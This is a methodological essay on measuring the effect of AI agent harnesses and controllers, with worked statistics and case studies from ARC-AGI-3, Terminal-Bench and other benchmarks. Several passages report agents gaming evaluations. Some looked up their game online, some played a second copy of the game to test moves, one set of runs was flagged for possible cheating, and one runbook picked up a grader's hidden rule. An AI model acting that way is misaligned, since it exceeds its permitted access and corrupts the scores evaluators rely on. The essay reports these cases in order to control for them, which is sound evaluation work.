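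Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation between runs. In one pair of runs at that setting, Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens, then phrased its next thought slightly differently. One run searched a single file, put its fix in the wrong place and failed, while the other searched the whole directory and succeeded.

The remedy is to repeat every condition, including the one without the controller. The number of repeats needed depends on the size of the effect and the size of the benchmark, as covered in the worked design below.

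### Repeating the runs that broke

Technical failures hit struggling agents more often because their runs last longer. In a hypothetical game, half of the runs go well, last 2 hours and score 100, while the other half go badly, last 20 hours and score 20. If every hour carries a 1 percent risk of an unrecoverable failure, 2 percent of the good runs and 18 percent of the bad ones break down. A researcher who repeats each broken run until one finishes will report an average of 63.6 instead of the true average of 60.

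Rodionov's rule guards against this by requiring a repeat of the whole block (one complete pass through the benchmark) when a failure hits many runs at once. Rodionov applied it once in July, when the host computer rebooted before half of a block's games had finished.

In October, Rodionov replaced one interrupted batch of mazes, three Terminal-Bench blocks in which some tasks never started, and an ARC-AGI-3 block in which an error occurred before a game's first move. In the Terminal-Bench and ARC-AGI-3 blocks, the agent had not done anything on the affected tasks, so its performance can't have influenced the failure.

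The rule does not help, however, when runs fail independently. A block then survives only if all its runs survive, so the surviving blocks contain the same surplus of quick runs. In the invented example, the average is again 63.6, and all the games in a block of 25 finish only 7 percent of the time.

In that case, it is better to resume the interrupted run from its saved files, as Rodionov's supervisor does, so that few runs need repeating. For those that do, a researcher can calculate the result twice, once with the score each interrupted run had reached and once with the score of its replacement. If runs with the controller score higher both times, interruptions are unlikely to explain the difference.

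### Tuned prompts and changed software

A developer who tries ten equally good prompts, runs each once and keeps the best will see an apparent gain of about 1.5 standard deviations over the average prompt. With the median spread of 1.5 points that Bjarnason and colleagues found, chance alone would produce a gain of 2.3 points. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against choosing the best run after seeing the results, and advises developers to measure the spread on their own system before treating a small difference as an improvement.

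In *DeltaSelect*, Conn (2026) repeatedly revised a coding agent's instructions over 13 evaluations on one fixed set of tasks. The final version cost 58 percent less than the first, a statistically significant drop. Its score rose from 36.5 to 42.4 percent, but that rise was not significant even before allowing for the repeated tries. Conn presents the method as a development tool and says it does not prove that the changes work on unseen tasks.

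The ARC-AGI-3 studies have the same weakness. Rodionov developed the May agent mostly on one public game and then reported an average that included that game. Freezing the prompt and testing it on tasks that were not used to write it would fix this.

Software changes can be just as misleading. Rodionov's text-only agent with GPT-5.5 scored 58.85 at high effort in July, but a slightly updated version averaged 53.19 in October. In between, Rodionov had moved to a newer version of Codex, sped up the game client and added a prompt for agents that keep losing. The July score comes from a single run, so the drop may be partly chance. Still, a new controller tested on the October software and compared with the July score would have started almost 6 points behind.

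Rodionov avoided this by rerunning the older design alongside the new ones. Conn insists on a fresh baseline in the same harness and version as the comparison. Model providers can also change their service without notice, so alternating between conditions over the same days is safest.

### Information the agent should not have had

In early versions of Rodionov's ARC-AGI-3 set-up, an agent could discover the real name of its game, search the web, and open a second copy of the game to try moves that didn't count. Rodionov went through the old logs and found one run that appeared to have downloaded outside material about its game and another that appeared to have used a second copy. Rodionov discarded the results from those versions, removed the names, cut off general internet access and blocked second copies.

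Leaks like these can distort comparisons as well as inflate scores. Rodionov noticed that the simpler agents, which had fewer instructions about how to work, were more likely to use the unintended routes. In an ablation, those agents are the control group, so the leak would have made the added parts look less useful than they were.

The search route that Rodionov found in October also affected the conditions unequally. Rodionov excluded four blocks from the stop-and-report agent, one from the specialised agent and none from the plain agent. On Terminal-Bench with GPT-5.5 at xhigh effort, the stop-and-report agent leads the plain agent by 0.9 points when its excluded block is left out and trails by 0.4 points when that block is included.

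Both figures could be biased. Keeping the block might credit the agent for answers it looked up, but dropping it might remove runs in which the agent was stuck and looked for help, which would again favour the easy runs. The proper remedy is to close the agent's route to outside information and repeat every condition, but Rodionov did not have the budget. A cheaper precaution is to search the logs of a small pilot for attempts to reach outside information, including failed ones, before paying for the main experiment.

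### Matching computation

Extra computation is harder to rule out because it can be a result of success as well as a cause. Comparing only runs that happened to use the same amount of computation doesn't solve this, because it might match controller runs that ended early with plain runs that went unusually far. The researcher has to set the budget before the runs begin, and there are three common ways to do so.

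#### Fixed budgets

The simplest way is to test the agent with and without the controller under the same limit. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti et al., 2026) did roughly this with agents that carry out tasks on websites. Three agents with add-on modules that store lessons or reusable procedures from earlier tasks could take 10 steps per task, while an agent without modules could take 15.

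On the WebArena benchmark, the plain agent, given a longer step limit, beat the best add-on by 2.0 to 3.8 points with each of three models and used 10 to 31 percent fewer tokens. Without the longer limit, the add-ons might have seemed to help when they were mainly adding computation. The extra steps may not explain the whole lead, though, because Hajimiri and colleagues also gave the plain agent a filter that removed duplicated text from web pages.

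The conditions were matched on steps because tokens could not be matched exactly. Tasks differ in length, agents choose their own actions, and each add-on used a different total number of tokens. Three runs per condition at least showed how much the results varied.

A fixed budget also has to cover whatever the controller adds. *ULTRADISCOVERY* (2026) allows every agent 200 paid actions but doesn't count the extra model calls its add-ons make. RHAE doesn't count such calls either. Two agents can therefore have the same official budget but cost very different amounts to run.

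#### Curves of score against cost

A researcher can also run the plain agent at several budgets, plot its scores, and check whether the controller's result lies above that curve. Rodionov's October figures allow a rough version of this comparison. With GPT-5.5, the plain agent scored 27.6 on ARC-AGI-3 using 9.4 million cost tokens at high effort, and 50.5 using 16.1 million at xhigh. Playing some games at high and the rest at xhigh would therefore score about 44 using 14.2 million. The stop-and-report agent at high effort also used 14.2 million and scored 34.9.

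By this test, the money would have been better spent on more reasoning effort. The same is true of GPT-5.6 Sol at xhigh, because the plain agent at max effort scored higher and cost less. At each model's highest tested setting, the study has no higher-effort run for comparison, but the instruction's gains were too small to distinguish from chance.

Whether a method's advantage shrinks or grows with the step limit can depend on whether it is measured as a ratio or in percentage points. *SCAFFOLD* (2026) tested web agents with limits of 10, 20 and 30 steps and reports that its advantage was widest at the tightest limit. Its ratio to the next-best method did fall from 1.5 to 1.35 as the limit rose, but its lead in percentage points grew from 6.6 to 11.1.

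#### Extra plain attempts

In the third control, the plain agent uses the controller's extra budget for fresh attempts. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) used this kind of baseline for early agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. GPT-4 with simple retries solved 92.0 percent of them for $2.51. More elaborate agents had to beat that success rate at a similar price to justify their design.

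Two systems given the same number of attempts can use different numbers of tokens. *SimAuthor* (2026) gave 100 attempts each to a plain sampler and an agent that writes scientific simulators. The agent used about 3.8 times as many tokens because it carried its history along, so an equal-token comparison would give the sampler about 380 attempts.

Independent attempts without a controller can be a strong baseline. *KernelGenBench* (2026) compared independent attempts at writing code for graphics chips with a fixed loop that returned error messages to the model. On tasks from one source, the loop solved 24 percent and independent attempts solved 28 percent. On problems that both failed, the loop's successive programs were much more alike than the independent attempts, which suggests that the model kept patching one idea.

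This control must choose among the attempts without seeing the official result, for example by using the tests that the agent is allowed to run. It also doesn't fit ARC-AGI-3, where each agent gets a single playthrough. More reasoning effort is the natural substitute there, but it doesn't always help. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, agent and benchmark.

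### Do harnesses hide ability, or do extra attempts find it?

Repeated attempts are also a way to check a well-known kind of claim about harnesses. In *ReCreate*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared five open-source harnesses, all using GPT-4o, on the 300 issues of SWE-bench Lite. Together, the harnesses solved 184 issues, but the best single harness solved only 147. The researchers conclude that the other 37 issues were within the model's ability and that the best harness kept it from solving them.

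Running five harnesses also means making five attempts at each task, and a single agent solves more tasks in five attempts than in one. Hao and colleagues report no repeated runs of the same harness for this comparison. Bjarnason and colleagues' results suggest what such runs would show.

| Five attempts | Average single attempt | Solved at least once | Solved all five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, once in each of five harnesses | 38–40% | 61% | 17% |
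| DeepSWE-preview, same harness | 34% | 53% | 16% |
| Devstral-2, same harness | 64% | 76% | 49% |

The first two rows are similar. Moving from one attempt to five adds 21 to 23 points across the harnesses. Repeating the same agent added 18.5 points for DeepSWE-preview and as much as 24.9 in another of Bjarnason and colleagues' combinations. So repeated attempts alone could produce a gap like the one Hao and colleagues found. The comparison is rough, because the models and issues differ and some of the five harnesses may already make several attempts internally.

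The best harness solved 147 issues and the others between 102 and 119, a larger difference than chance usually produces. The data support the claim that a harness changes how often a model succeeds, but they don't show that there were particular issues the model couldn't solve in the best harness. Hao and colleagues could test that by running the best harness five times. If those runs together solved about 184 issues, the other harnesses would have added nothing beyond extra attempts.

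### A worked design

An experiment on a continuation prompt could combine these controls by running two models under four conditions each:

| Condition | What happens when the agent stops |
|---|---|
| Plain | The run ends. |
| Empty turn | The script sends a neutral notice that the session is still open. |
| Scripted prompt | The script sends the prompt under test. |
| Extra computation | No script acts. The agent gets more reasoning effort or fresh attempts, up to the scripted condition's average cost. |

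The empty turn serves the same purpose as the marker-only condition in Lee and colleagues' study of rule-breaking. It should come at the same points as the scripted prompt and have the same maximum number of repeats. The researcher can run a pilot on other tasks to estimate the budget for extra computation and choose the most effective way to use it.

All four conditions need the same crash recovery, or the scripted condition would get credit for restarting agents that crashed. They also need the same software, dates and restrictions on outside information. The tasks should be new to both models and to whoever wrote the prompt. They should not be too hard, or so easy that an agent already solves nearly all of them and has little room to improve.

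Each question then has its own comparison:

| Question | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Does installing the controller raise the score? | Scripted prompt minus plain |
| Does it help just to resume the agent? | Empty turn minus plain |
| Does the wording help? | Scripted prompt minus empty turn |
| Is the script a good use of the money? | Scripted prompt minus extra computation |
| Does one model gain more from the wording? | The wording effect for one model minus that for the other |

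The wording effect includes any additional work the prompt causes, such as when an agent works twice as long after "keep going" as after an empty notice. The comparison with extra computation shows whether that work was a good use of computation.

The researcher should include every run in its assigned condition, even if the agent never stopped early and so never received a message. Leaving those runs out of the scripted condition would remove the agents that finished without help. The researcher should also choose one main comparison in advance, since making five comparisons raises the odds that at least one shows a difference by chance.

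### How many runs?

Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation between repeated runs of the whole benchmark and $d$ the difference the researcher wants to detect. For an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent significance level, each condition needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

runs. With the 1.5-point spread that Bjarnason and colleagues found on 500 tasks, detecting 2 points takes 9 runs per condition and detecting 1 point takes 36.

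Smaller benchmarks are noisier. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, Rodionov's repeated October runs had a standard deviation of about 2.7 points. The largest gain from the stop-and-report instruction was 2.25 points, or two tasks. Confirming a gain of that size would take about 23 runs per condition, but the standard deviation is uncertain, so the number needed could be anywhere from 12 to 55. With three runs per condition, Rodionov could reliably detect only differences of about 6 points or more.

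A 5-point effect is a more realistic target for the full design. Detecting it takes 5 runs per condition for each model, so two models and four conditions require 40 passes through the benchmark, or 3,560 task runs. Detecting a 5-point difference between the two models' gains takes nearly twice as many runs, because that comparison combines the noise of four conditions. Detecting a 2.25-point effect would take 184 passes. If every pass cost as much as Rodionov's plain GPT-5.5 agent at high effort, about $174 at list prices, the 5-point version would cost roughly $7,000 and the 2.25-point version $32,000.

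Repeating the same tasks shows only whether the prompt helps on those tasks. A prompt may help on some and hurt on others, and another set of 89 could give a different average. If $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true effect between tasks and $v$ the average variance of a single pass-or-fail result on one task, then $T$ tasks with $R$ runs each give a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2 + 2v/R}{T}}$$

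More repeats reduce only the noise between runs. If the controller's effect has a standard deviation of 15 points across tasks, 89 tasks leave a standard error of 1.6 points even with unlimited repeats, which is too large to confirm a 2.25-point gain. With Terminal-Bench's noise, confirming that gain would take about 1,000 tasks with three runs each, or 2,300 tasks with one run each. A researcher who wants a general answer from a fixed number of runs should therefore add new tasks before repeating old ones.

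### The most a model can do

Safety testers often ask instead whether a model can do something dangerous at all. A determined user could try several harnesses, rewrite the prompts after each failure and pay for many attempts. A tester who wants to anticipate that user should do the same, even though doing so would spoil a comparison between controllers. On CORE-Bench, for example, GPT-5.4 scored 51 percent in the benchmark's own harness and 95 percent in Codex.

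The appropriate score also depends on how the agent will be used. DeepSWE-preview solved 34 percent of tasks in an average attempt, 53 percent at least once in five attempts, and 16 percent all five times. The 53 percent figure is relevant to a user who can recognise success and try again, while the other two matter more to a company that wants to leave the agent unattended.

Leaks remain a problem because an answer copied from the web doesn't show that the model could have produced it. A failed search for dangerous ability is also weak evidence that the ability is absent if little effort went into the search. For ARC-AGI-3, Rodionov recommends raising the limit of 1,500 actions per level in tests that aim for the highest possible score, and reports such attempts separately from the controlled ablation.

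A fair comparison between models must treat them equally. A tester can run every model in the same harness, which is simple but may suit some models better than others. Or the tester can look for the best harness for each model, using the same tuning budget for each and a final test on tasks not used for tuning.

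## Can a controller make up for a weaker model?

On ARC-AGI-3, a controller can make up for a weaker model, at least in average score. In Rodionov's October study, GPT-5.5 in the specialised agent scored about the same as the newer GPT-5.6 Sol in the plain agent, but used almost four times as many cost tokens. The table shows both models at xhigh effort. The brackets give cost tokens for the 25 games, in millions.

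| Model | Plain agent | Specialised agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.45 (16.08) | 71.11 (63.64) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.81 (16.30) | 92.24 (27.03) |

Switching from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol added 20.4 points with the plain agent and 21.1 with the specialised one. Switching from the plain agent to the specialised one added 20.7 points with GPT-5.5 and 21.4 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The two changes helped about equally, and neither helped less when the other was already in place.

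In the plain agent, the newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, used about as many cost tokens as GPT-5.5. In the specialised agent, it used less than half as many. Compared with the plain agent, the specialised agent multiplied token use by 4.0 with GPT-5.5 and by 1.7 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

More reasoning effort could replace the specialised agent in the same way. GPT-5.5 scored 53.19 in the specialised agent at high effort and 50.45 in the plain agent at xhigh. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.24 in the specialised agent at xhigh and 89.59 in the plain agent at max. The specialised agent scored slightly higher in both cases, but used 4.0 and 1.8 times as many tokens, respectively.

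GPT-5.5 with the specialised agent would be cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol only if Sol cost more than 3.9 times as much per cost token as GPT-5.5. A developer who already uses the strongest available model can't switch to a stronger one, so of the two improvements, only the controller is available to them.

### What equal averages can hide

The scores of 71.11 and 70.81 don't show that the two agents solved the same games. An agent could average 72 by playing 18 of the 25 games perfectly and scoring zero on the rest, or by finishing all 25 with 18 percent more moves than the human baseline on every level. The second kind of agent would be far more useful to someone who needs every game finished.

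Two agents with the same average score can also differ in reliability. An agent that scores 100 on a game in one run and 40 in the next has the same average as one that scores 70 both times.

"Weaker" and "stronger" here describe results on ARC-AGI-3, which don't predict performance on new tasks. The specialised agent's controller depends on levels and GAME_OVER, so it can't help GPT-5.5 on mazes or terminal tasks. The newer model's advantage on ARC-AGI-3 didn't carry over very well either. In the plain agent at xhigh effort, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.35 on single mazes, compared with 63.32 for GPT-5.5, though it used less than half the tokens. On Terminal-Bench it led by 84.27 to 82.77, a difference of one or two tasks.

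### The case that the model matters more

Rodionov's July study, which compared four agent variants, gives more weight to the model. The table averages the scores of all four.

| Model | High effort | Xhigh effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34.36 | 48.05 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.50 | 72.52 |

Switching from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 added about 24 points at either effort setting, and raising the effort from high to xhigh added about 14 with either model. With the model and effort fixed, the best and worst variants were only 5 to 14 points apart. At the same effort, even the worst variant with GPT-5.5 beat the best one with GPT-5.4, by 51.16 to 39.16 at high and 69.70 to 53.72 at xhigh. The GPT-5.4 agents in these comparisons also used almost three times as many cost tokens.

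The two studies can both be right because they removed different things. All four variants in the July study already had a controller written for ARC-AGI-3, which handled resets and prompted for an analysis of each failure, and all had to keep notes on the game. The July study therefore measured what further requirements added. The plain agent in the October study had none of this, so a controller could add much more.

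The text-only variant finished all the public games with GPT-5.6 Sol at max effort in 10,111 actions, 41 percent fewer than the total of the human baselines. The verification variant used 7,758. The text-only variant still had scripted resets and prompts after failures, so its success doesn't show that the model could do without a controller.

GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may have seen the public games in training, a concern Rodionov raises for them but not for GPT-5.4. If they did, comparing the three would overstate how much the model matters. Hiding the games' names doesn't rule this out, since a model might still recognise a game from its screens. The gains from higher effort settings are safer evidence than comparisons between models, because raising the setting doesn't change what a model saw in training, though it might help the model recall it.

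### Cheap models in an elaborate harness

A more elaborate controller might do more for a weaker model. *StateM* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested one on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The system gives the agent a runbook, a file that divides the work into phases such as planning, implementation, checking and repair. To move to the next phase, the agent has to ask the system, which runs the current phase's checks and keeps the agent in that phase if any fail. If the agent tries to stop early, a hook sends it back with a list of what remains.

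In one task, the agent must set up a web server for a code repository, and it can't submit its work until it has copied the repository, changed a file, uploaded the change and fetched the resulting page. GPT-5.5 failed all five attempts at this task without the system and passed all five with it.

Qin and colleagues developed the runbook with GPT-5.5 and then gave it unchanged to other models. Scores are percentages of attempts that passed, with five attempts per task.

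| Model | Reference score | With StateM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 83.1 | 92.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh | 84.9 | 95.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 76.7 | 85.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash, same runbook | 82.7 | 82.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash, adapted runbook | 82.7 | 88.1 |

With the runbook, GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper model than Sol, slightly outscored Sol's reference result. Only Luna had the better harness in that comparison, so it isn't clear evidence that a harness can make up for a weaker model. When Sol used the same runbook, it was again 10 points ahead.

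The reference scores come from earlier published runs rather than from new runs alongside StateM. This is probably not a serious problem for the first two rows, because Rodionov's plain agent scored 82.8 and 84.3 with the same models at the same effort.

The bigger problem is that Qin and colleagues developed the runbook on the same 89 tasks used for the final scores. They gave it no hidden tests or solutions, but repeated feedback can reveal what a test requires. In the benchmark's DNA-insertion tasks, for example, the checking program accepts only the left-most of several valid positions, a rule missing from the instructions. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the runbook could pick up this rule from feedback alone. One such task went from zero to five passes with GPT-5.5, which accounts for 1.1 of the 9 points gained. The score for Sol also includes nine runs flagged for possible cheating,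 and counting those as failures lowers it to 93.3.

The gains were much smaller on tasks not used in development. Qin and colleagues wrote separate runbooks for six kinds of business task and tested them with GPT-5.6 Luna. Scores rose by 5.6 points on the tasks used for development. On new tasks of the same kinds, they rose by 0.6 points if each kind is weighted equally, or 1.3 if each task is. Two kinds gained 9 and 12 points, while two others lost 3 to 4. In one of the cases where scores fell, the runbook emphasised small, backward-compatible changes, but the task was to carry a change through the whole codebase.

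DeepSeek's final evaluation cost about $15, and adapting the runbook cost another $37. A public run of GPT-5.6 Sol at max effort cost a reported $575 and scored 83.4. DeepSeek was already close to that score before it got the runbook, at 82.7. The harness added 5.4 points, but most of the saving came from the model's low price.

### Does the advantage fade as models improve?

If stronger models work out good procedures for themselves, a controller should matter less with each new model. Rodionov connects this idea with *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay in which Sutton argues for general methods that benefit from growing computation. The October results can be used to test the idea, but the answer depends on how one measures the controller's advantage.

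Let $G$ be the score of the stop-and-report agent, the better of the two general agents, and $A$ the score of the specialised agent. The lead is $A - G$. The most that any controller could add is $100 - G$, so the share of the shortfall that the specialised agent removes is

$$\frac{A - G}{100 - G}$$

For GPT-5.5 at high effort, this is (53.19 - 34.86)/(100 - 34.86), or 28 percent. The last column is the specialised agent's extra cost tokens divided by its lead.

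| Model and effort | Lead in points | Share of shortfall removed | Extra cost tokens per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 18.3 | 28% | 2.7 million |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 18.8 | 39% | 2.3 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh | 14.9 | 66% | 0.7 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 6.9 | 76% | 1.2 million |

The specialised agent's lead over the stop-and-report agent shrank from 18.3 points in the weakest setting to 6.9 in the strongest. Part of that decline was unavoidable, because the stop-and-report agent scored 90.96 in the strongest setting, which left at most 9.04 points to gain. As a share of the points available to gain, the lead grew from about a quarter to three quarters, and each extra point cost less.

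Which measure matters depends on the use. As models improve, the specialised agent adds less to the total score, but it may help more if someone has to deal with every failure by hand, since a drop in lost points from 9 to 2 could remove most of that work. The share of lost points it recovers is also less stable when there are few points left to gain. If the specialised agent's average in the last setting were two points lower, its share would fall from 76 to 54 percent.

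StateM's gains didn't shrink much between these two models either. They were 9.0 points with GPT-5.5 and 10.4 with GPT-5.6 Sol (8.4 without the flagged runs).

### A prediction written down in advance

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested the same idea in a preregistered study, which means that the predictions were on record before the data came in. GAIA is a benchmark of questions that require web browsing, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Starace used 53 questions from its easiest level and 86 from the next, and planned three attempts at each with five models in three harnesses:

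- a plain loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools
- a planner-actor-rater harness, in which the model takes three roles in turn
- a planner-then-executor harness, in which the model first writes a plan without tools and then gets the plan in a fresh prompt and carries it out

Starace predicted that the most capable models would show the smallest differences between harnesses. The table shows the gap in accuracy between each model's best and worst harness, excluding runs that a fault in Anthropic's service broke.

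| Model | Gap at Level 1 (points) | Gap at Level 2 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

At Level 1, the three Claude models fit the prediction, with stronger models showing smaller gaps between harnesses. At Level 2 the prediction fails, because Opus, the strongest of the three, has the largest gap, with 56 percent accuracy in the plain loop and 84 percent in the planner-actor-rater harness. One possible explanation is that a harness helps only when the model is capable enough to use its structure and the task is hard enough to need it. Haiku's results fit the first condition, since at Level 1 the planner-then-executor harness cut its accuracy to 22.6 percent, about half of what it reached in its best harness.

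The size of the reversal is uncertain. The service fault occurred when Claude models fetched web pages, and it broke about a fifth of Opus's Level 2 runs in the two structured harnesses. Those runs may have involved harder questions, so excluding them could inflate these harnesses' scores. If broken runs count as wrong answers, the Level 2 gaps for Haiku, Sonnet and Opus are 20, 10 and 14 points, with no clear trend.

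Two other features of the study limit what it can show about controllers. The plain loop had a web browser, while the structured harnesses had a search tool and a text editor, so the plain loop's lower scores may partly reflect the difference in tools. Starace also switched off the models' extended reasoning. A model that can't reason at length before acting probably gains more from a separate planning step than Rodionov's agents would at xhigh or max effort.

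The structured harnesses reduced the agents' work, unlike Rodionov's controllers. At Level 2, agents made 22 tool calls per attempt in the plain loop, compared with 9 in the planner-actor-rater harness and 6 in the planner-then-executor harness.

### When the harness withholds the model's own reasoning

Some of the largest harness effects on strong models come from how the harness manages context, not from prompts. ARC Prize tests models on ARC-AGI-3 in two set-ups. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other, called a provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

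According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra at max effort scored 62.7 percent in the standard set-up, at a cost of $26,098, and 98.6 percent with the adapter, at a cost of $17,332. The adapter run cost less because the agent could build on its earlier work. Reasoning effort mattered much less with the adapter. From medium to max effort, the score rose from 38.6 to 62.7 percent in the standard set-up but stayed between 98.4 and 99.9 percent with the adapter.

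The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, shows the same pattern. It scored 70.3 percent in the standard set-up and 100 percent in the adapted one, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also benefited. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the model's gain to retained reasoning and compaction. In one game where no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six.

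A very strong model can still score 30 points lower because of its harness, but this is weak evidence that such models need a scripted controller. The adapter gives the model back its own earlier reasoning and doesn't tell it how to work. Even a perfect player might have to repeat its reasoning if it lost it between moves. GPT-6 Astra's scores also come from games that ARC Prize does not publish, so they are better evidence of what strong models can do in unfamiliar games than Rodionov's results on the public ones.

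### Parts that a newer model no longer needed

Anthropic describes how one of its engineers removed parts of a harness for building complete web applications over several hours as new Claude models came out. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the harness regularly cleared the conversation and started a fresh agent from written notes, because the model tended to wrap up its work early as it approached what it took to be its context limit. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this, so the engineer removed the restarts. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says they had become "dead weight". Huntley's shell loop starts each pass afresh for a related reason, so its value may also depend on the model.

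The engineer next removed the sprints, in which the agent built one feature at a time. Claude Opus 4.6 worked coherently for more than two hours without them. The engineer kept a planner, because without one the agent built applications with fewer features. The engineer also kept a separate evaluator, but it now checked the work after the build instead of after every sprint. In a music program, it found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything.

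The engineer had first tried cutting many parts of the controller at once. The results got worse, and it was hard to tell which part had mattered, so the engineer switched to removing one part at a time. These findings are one person's judgements of a few long runs, without repeated trials, but they make it plausible that a controller's parts become unnecessary at different times, starting with those that correct a habit the new model doesn't have. Anthropic expects better models to change which harnesses are useful without reducing their number, since better models also make harder tasks worth trying.

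### Which procedures can a model absorb?

Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, argue that some of the procedures a harness carries out won't fit into a model the same size as the one it controls. A developer therefore may not be able to train that model to follow such a procedure by itself.

One theoretical example is finding a route on a map of one-way roads. The model only has to look up whether a road leads directly from one place to another. A script keeps a list of the places reached so far, queries the model about the roads leading out of them, and adds each new place to the list. With 100 places, the script needs at most 10,000 queries to determine whether any route connects the start to the goal.

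Now suppose the model must give the answer itself after seeing the whole map. Most language models are transformers, which have a fixed number of layers and so can do only a limited number of steps in sequence before writing each token. Gai and colleagues assume that no system with a fixed number of sequential steps can solve the route problem on every map, even if it does a great deal of work in parallel at each step. Formally, they assume that $\mathsf{NL} \not\subseteq \mathsf{TC}^0$, which most experts believe but nobody has proved.

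Writing out some reasoning first would give the model more steps, but the proof shows that a little doesn't help. If the model writes $c \log_2 n$ tokens for an input of length $n$, choosing from $k$ symbols, the number of possible texts is

$$k^{c \log_2 n} = n^{c \log_2 k}$$

This grows only as a power of $n$, so a larger system could check every possible text at once with two more layers of steps. It would still have a fixed number of steps, so by the assumption it would fail on some maps.

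The theorem doesn't apply to most coding agents, because they can reason for thousands of tokens and can write and run a route-finding program. The theorem also covers the hardest maps of unlimited size, not typical ones. Rodionov's controllers don't run a search, and their rule to reset after GAME_OVER is simple enough for any current model to follow. If an agent doesn't follow such a rule reliably, the cause is more likely its habits than a limit on what it can compute.

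Gai and colleagues tested the idea with tiny models trained to produce correctly nested brackets or solve box-pushing puzzles. They added a harness that searched or backtracked, then trained new models of the same size on records of the harness at work. These new models never matched the model with the harness, however much training or data they had. Larger models did, and so did same-sized models when the harness was simpler, at least on familiar kinds of problem. In an arithmetic task with 20 steps, a model without a harness caught up once it had learned to write out 19 of them. The harnesses could also check whether a step was promising or correct, so part of their advantage may have come from better information.

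The same pattern appeared with Qwen3-1.7B on competition mathematics. The harness collected many attempts at each problem and had the model combine them in stages, reaching 43.6 percent with 85 calls per problem. A student model of the same size, trained to write out the whole process in one go, levelled off at about 36 percent. A student with 4 billion parameters closed the gap, but larger models start out better at mathematics, so it may have caught up without learning much of the procedure.

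Gai and colleagues also put this harness around QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model trained specifically to write olympiad proofs. The harness produced a clear gain with 40 calls per problem, but not with seven or fewer.
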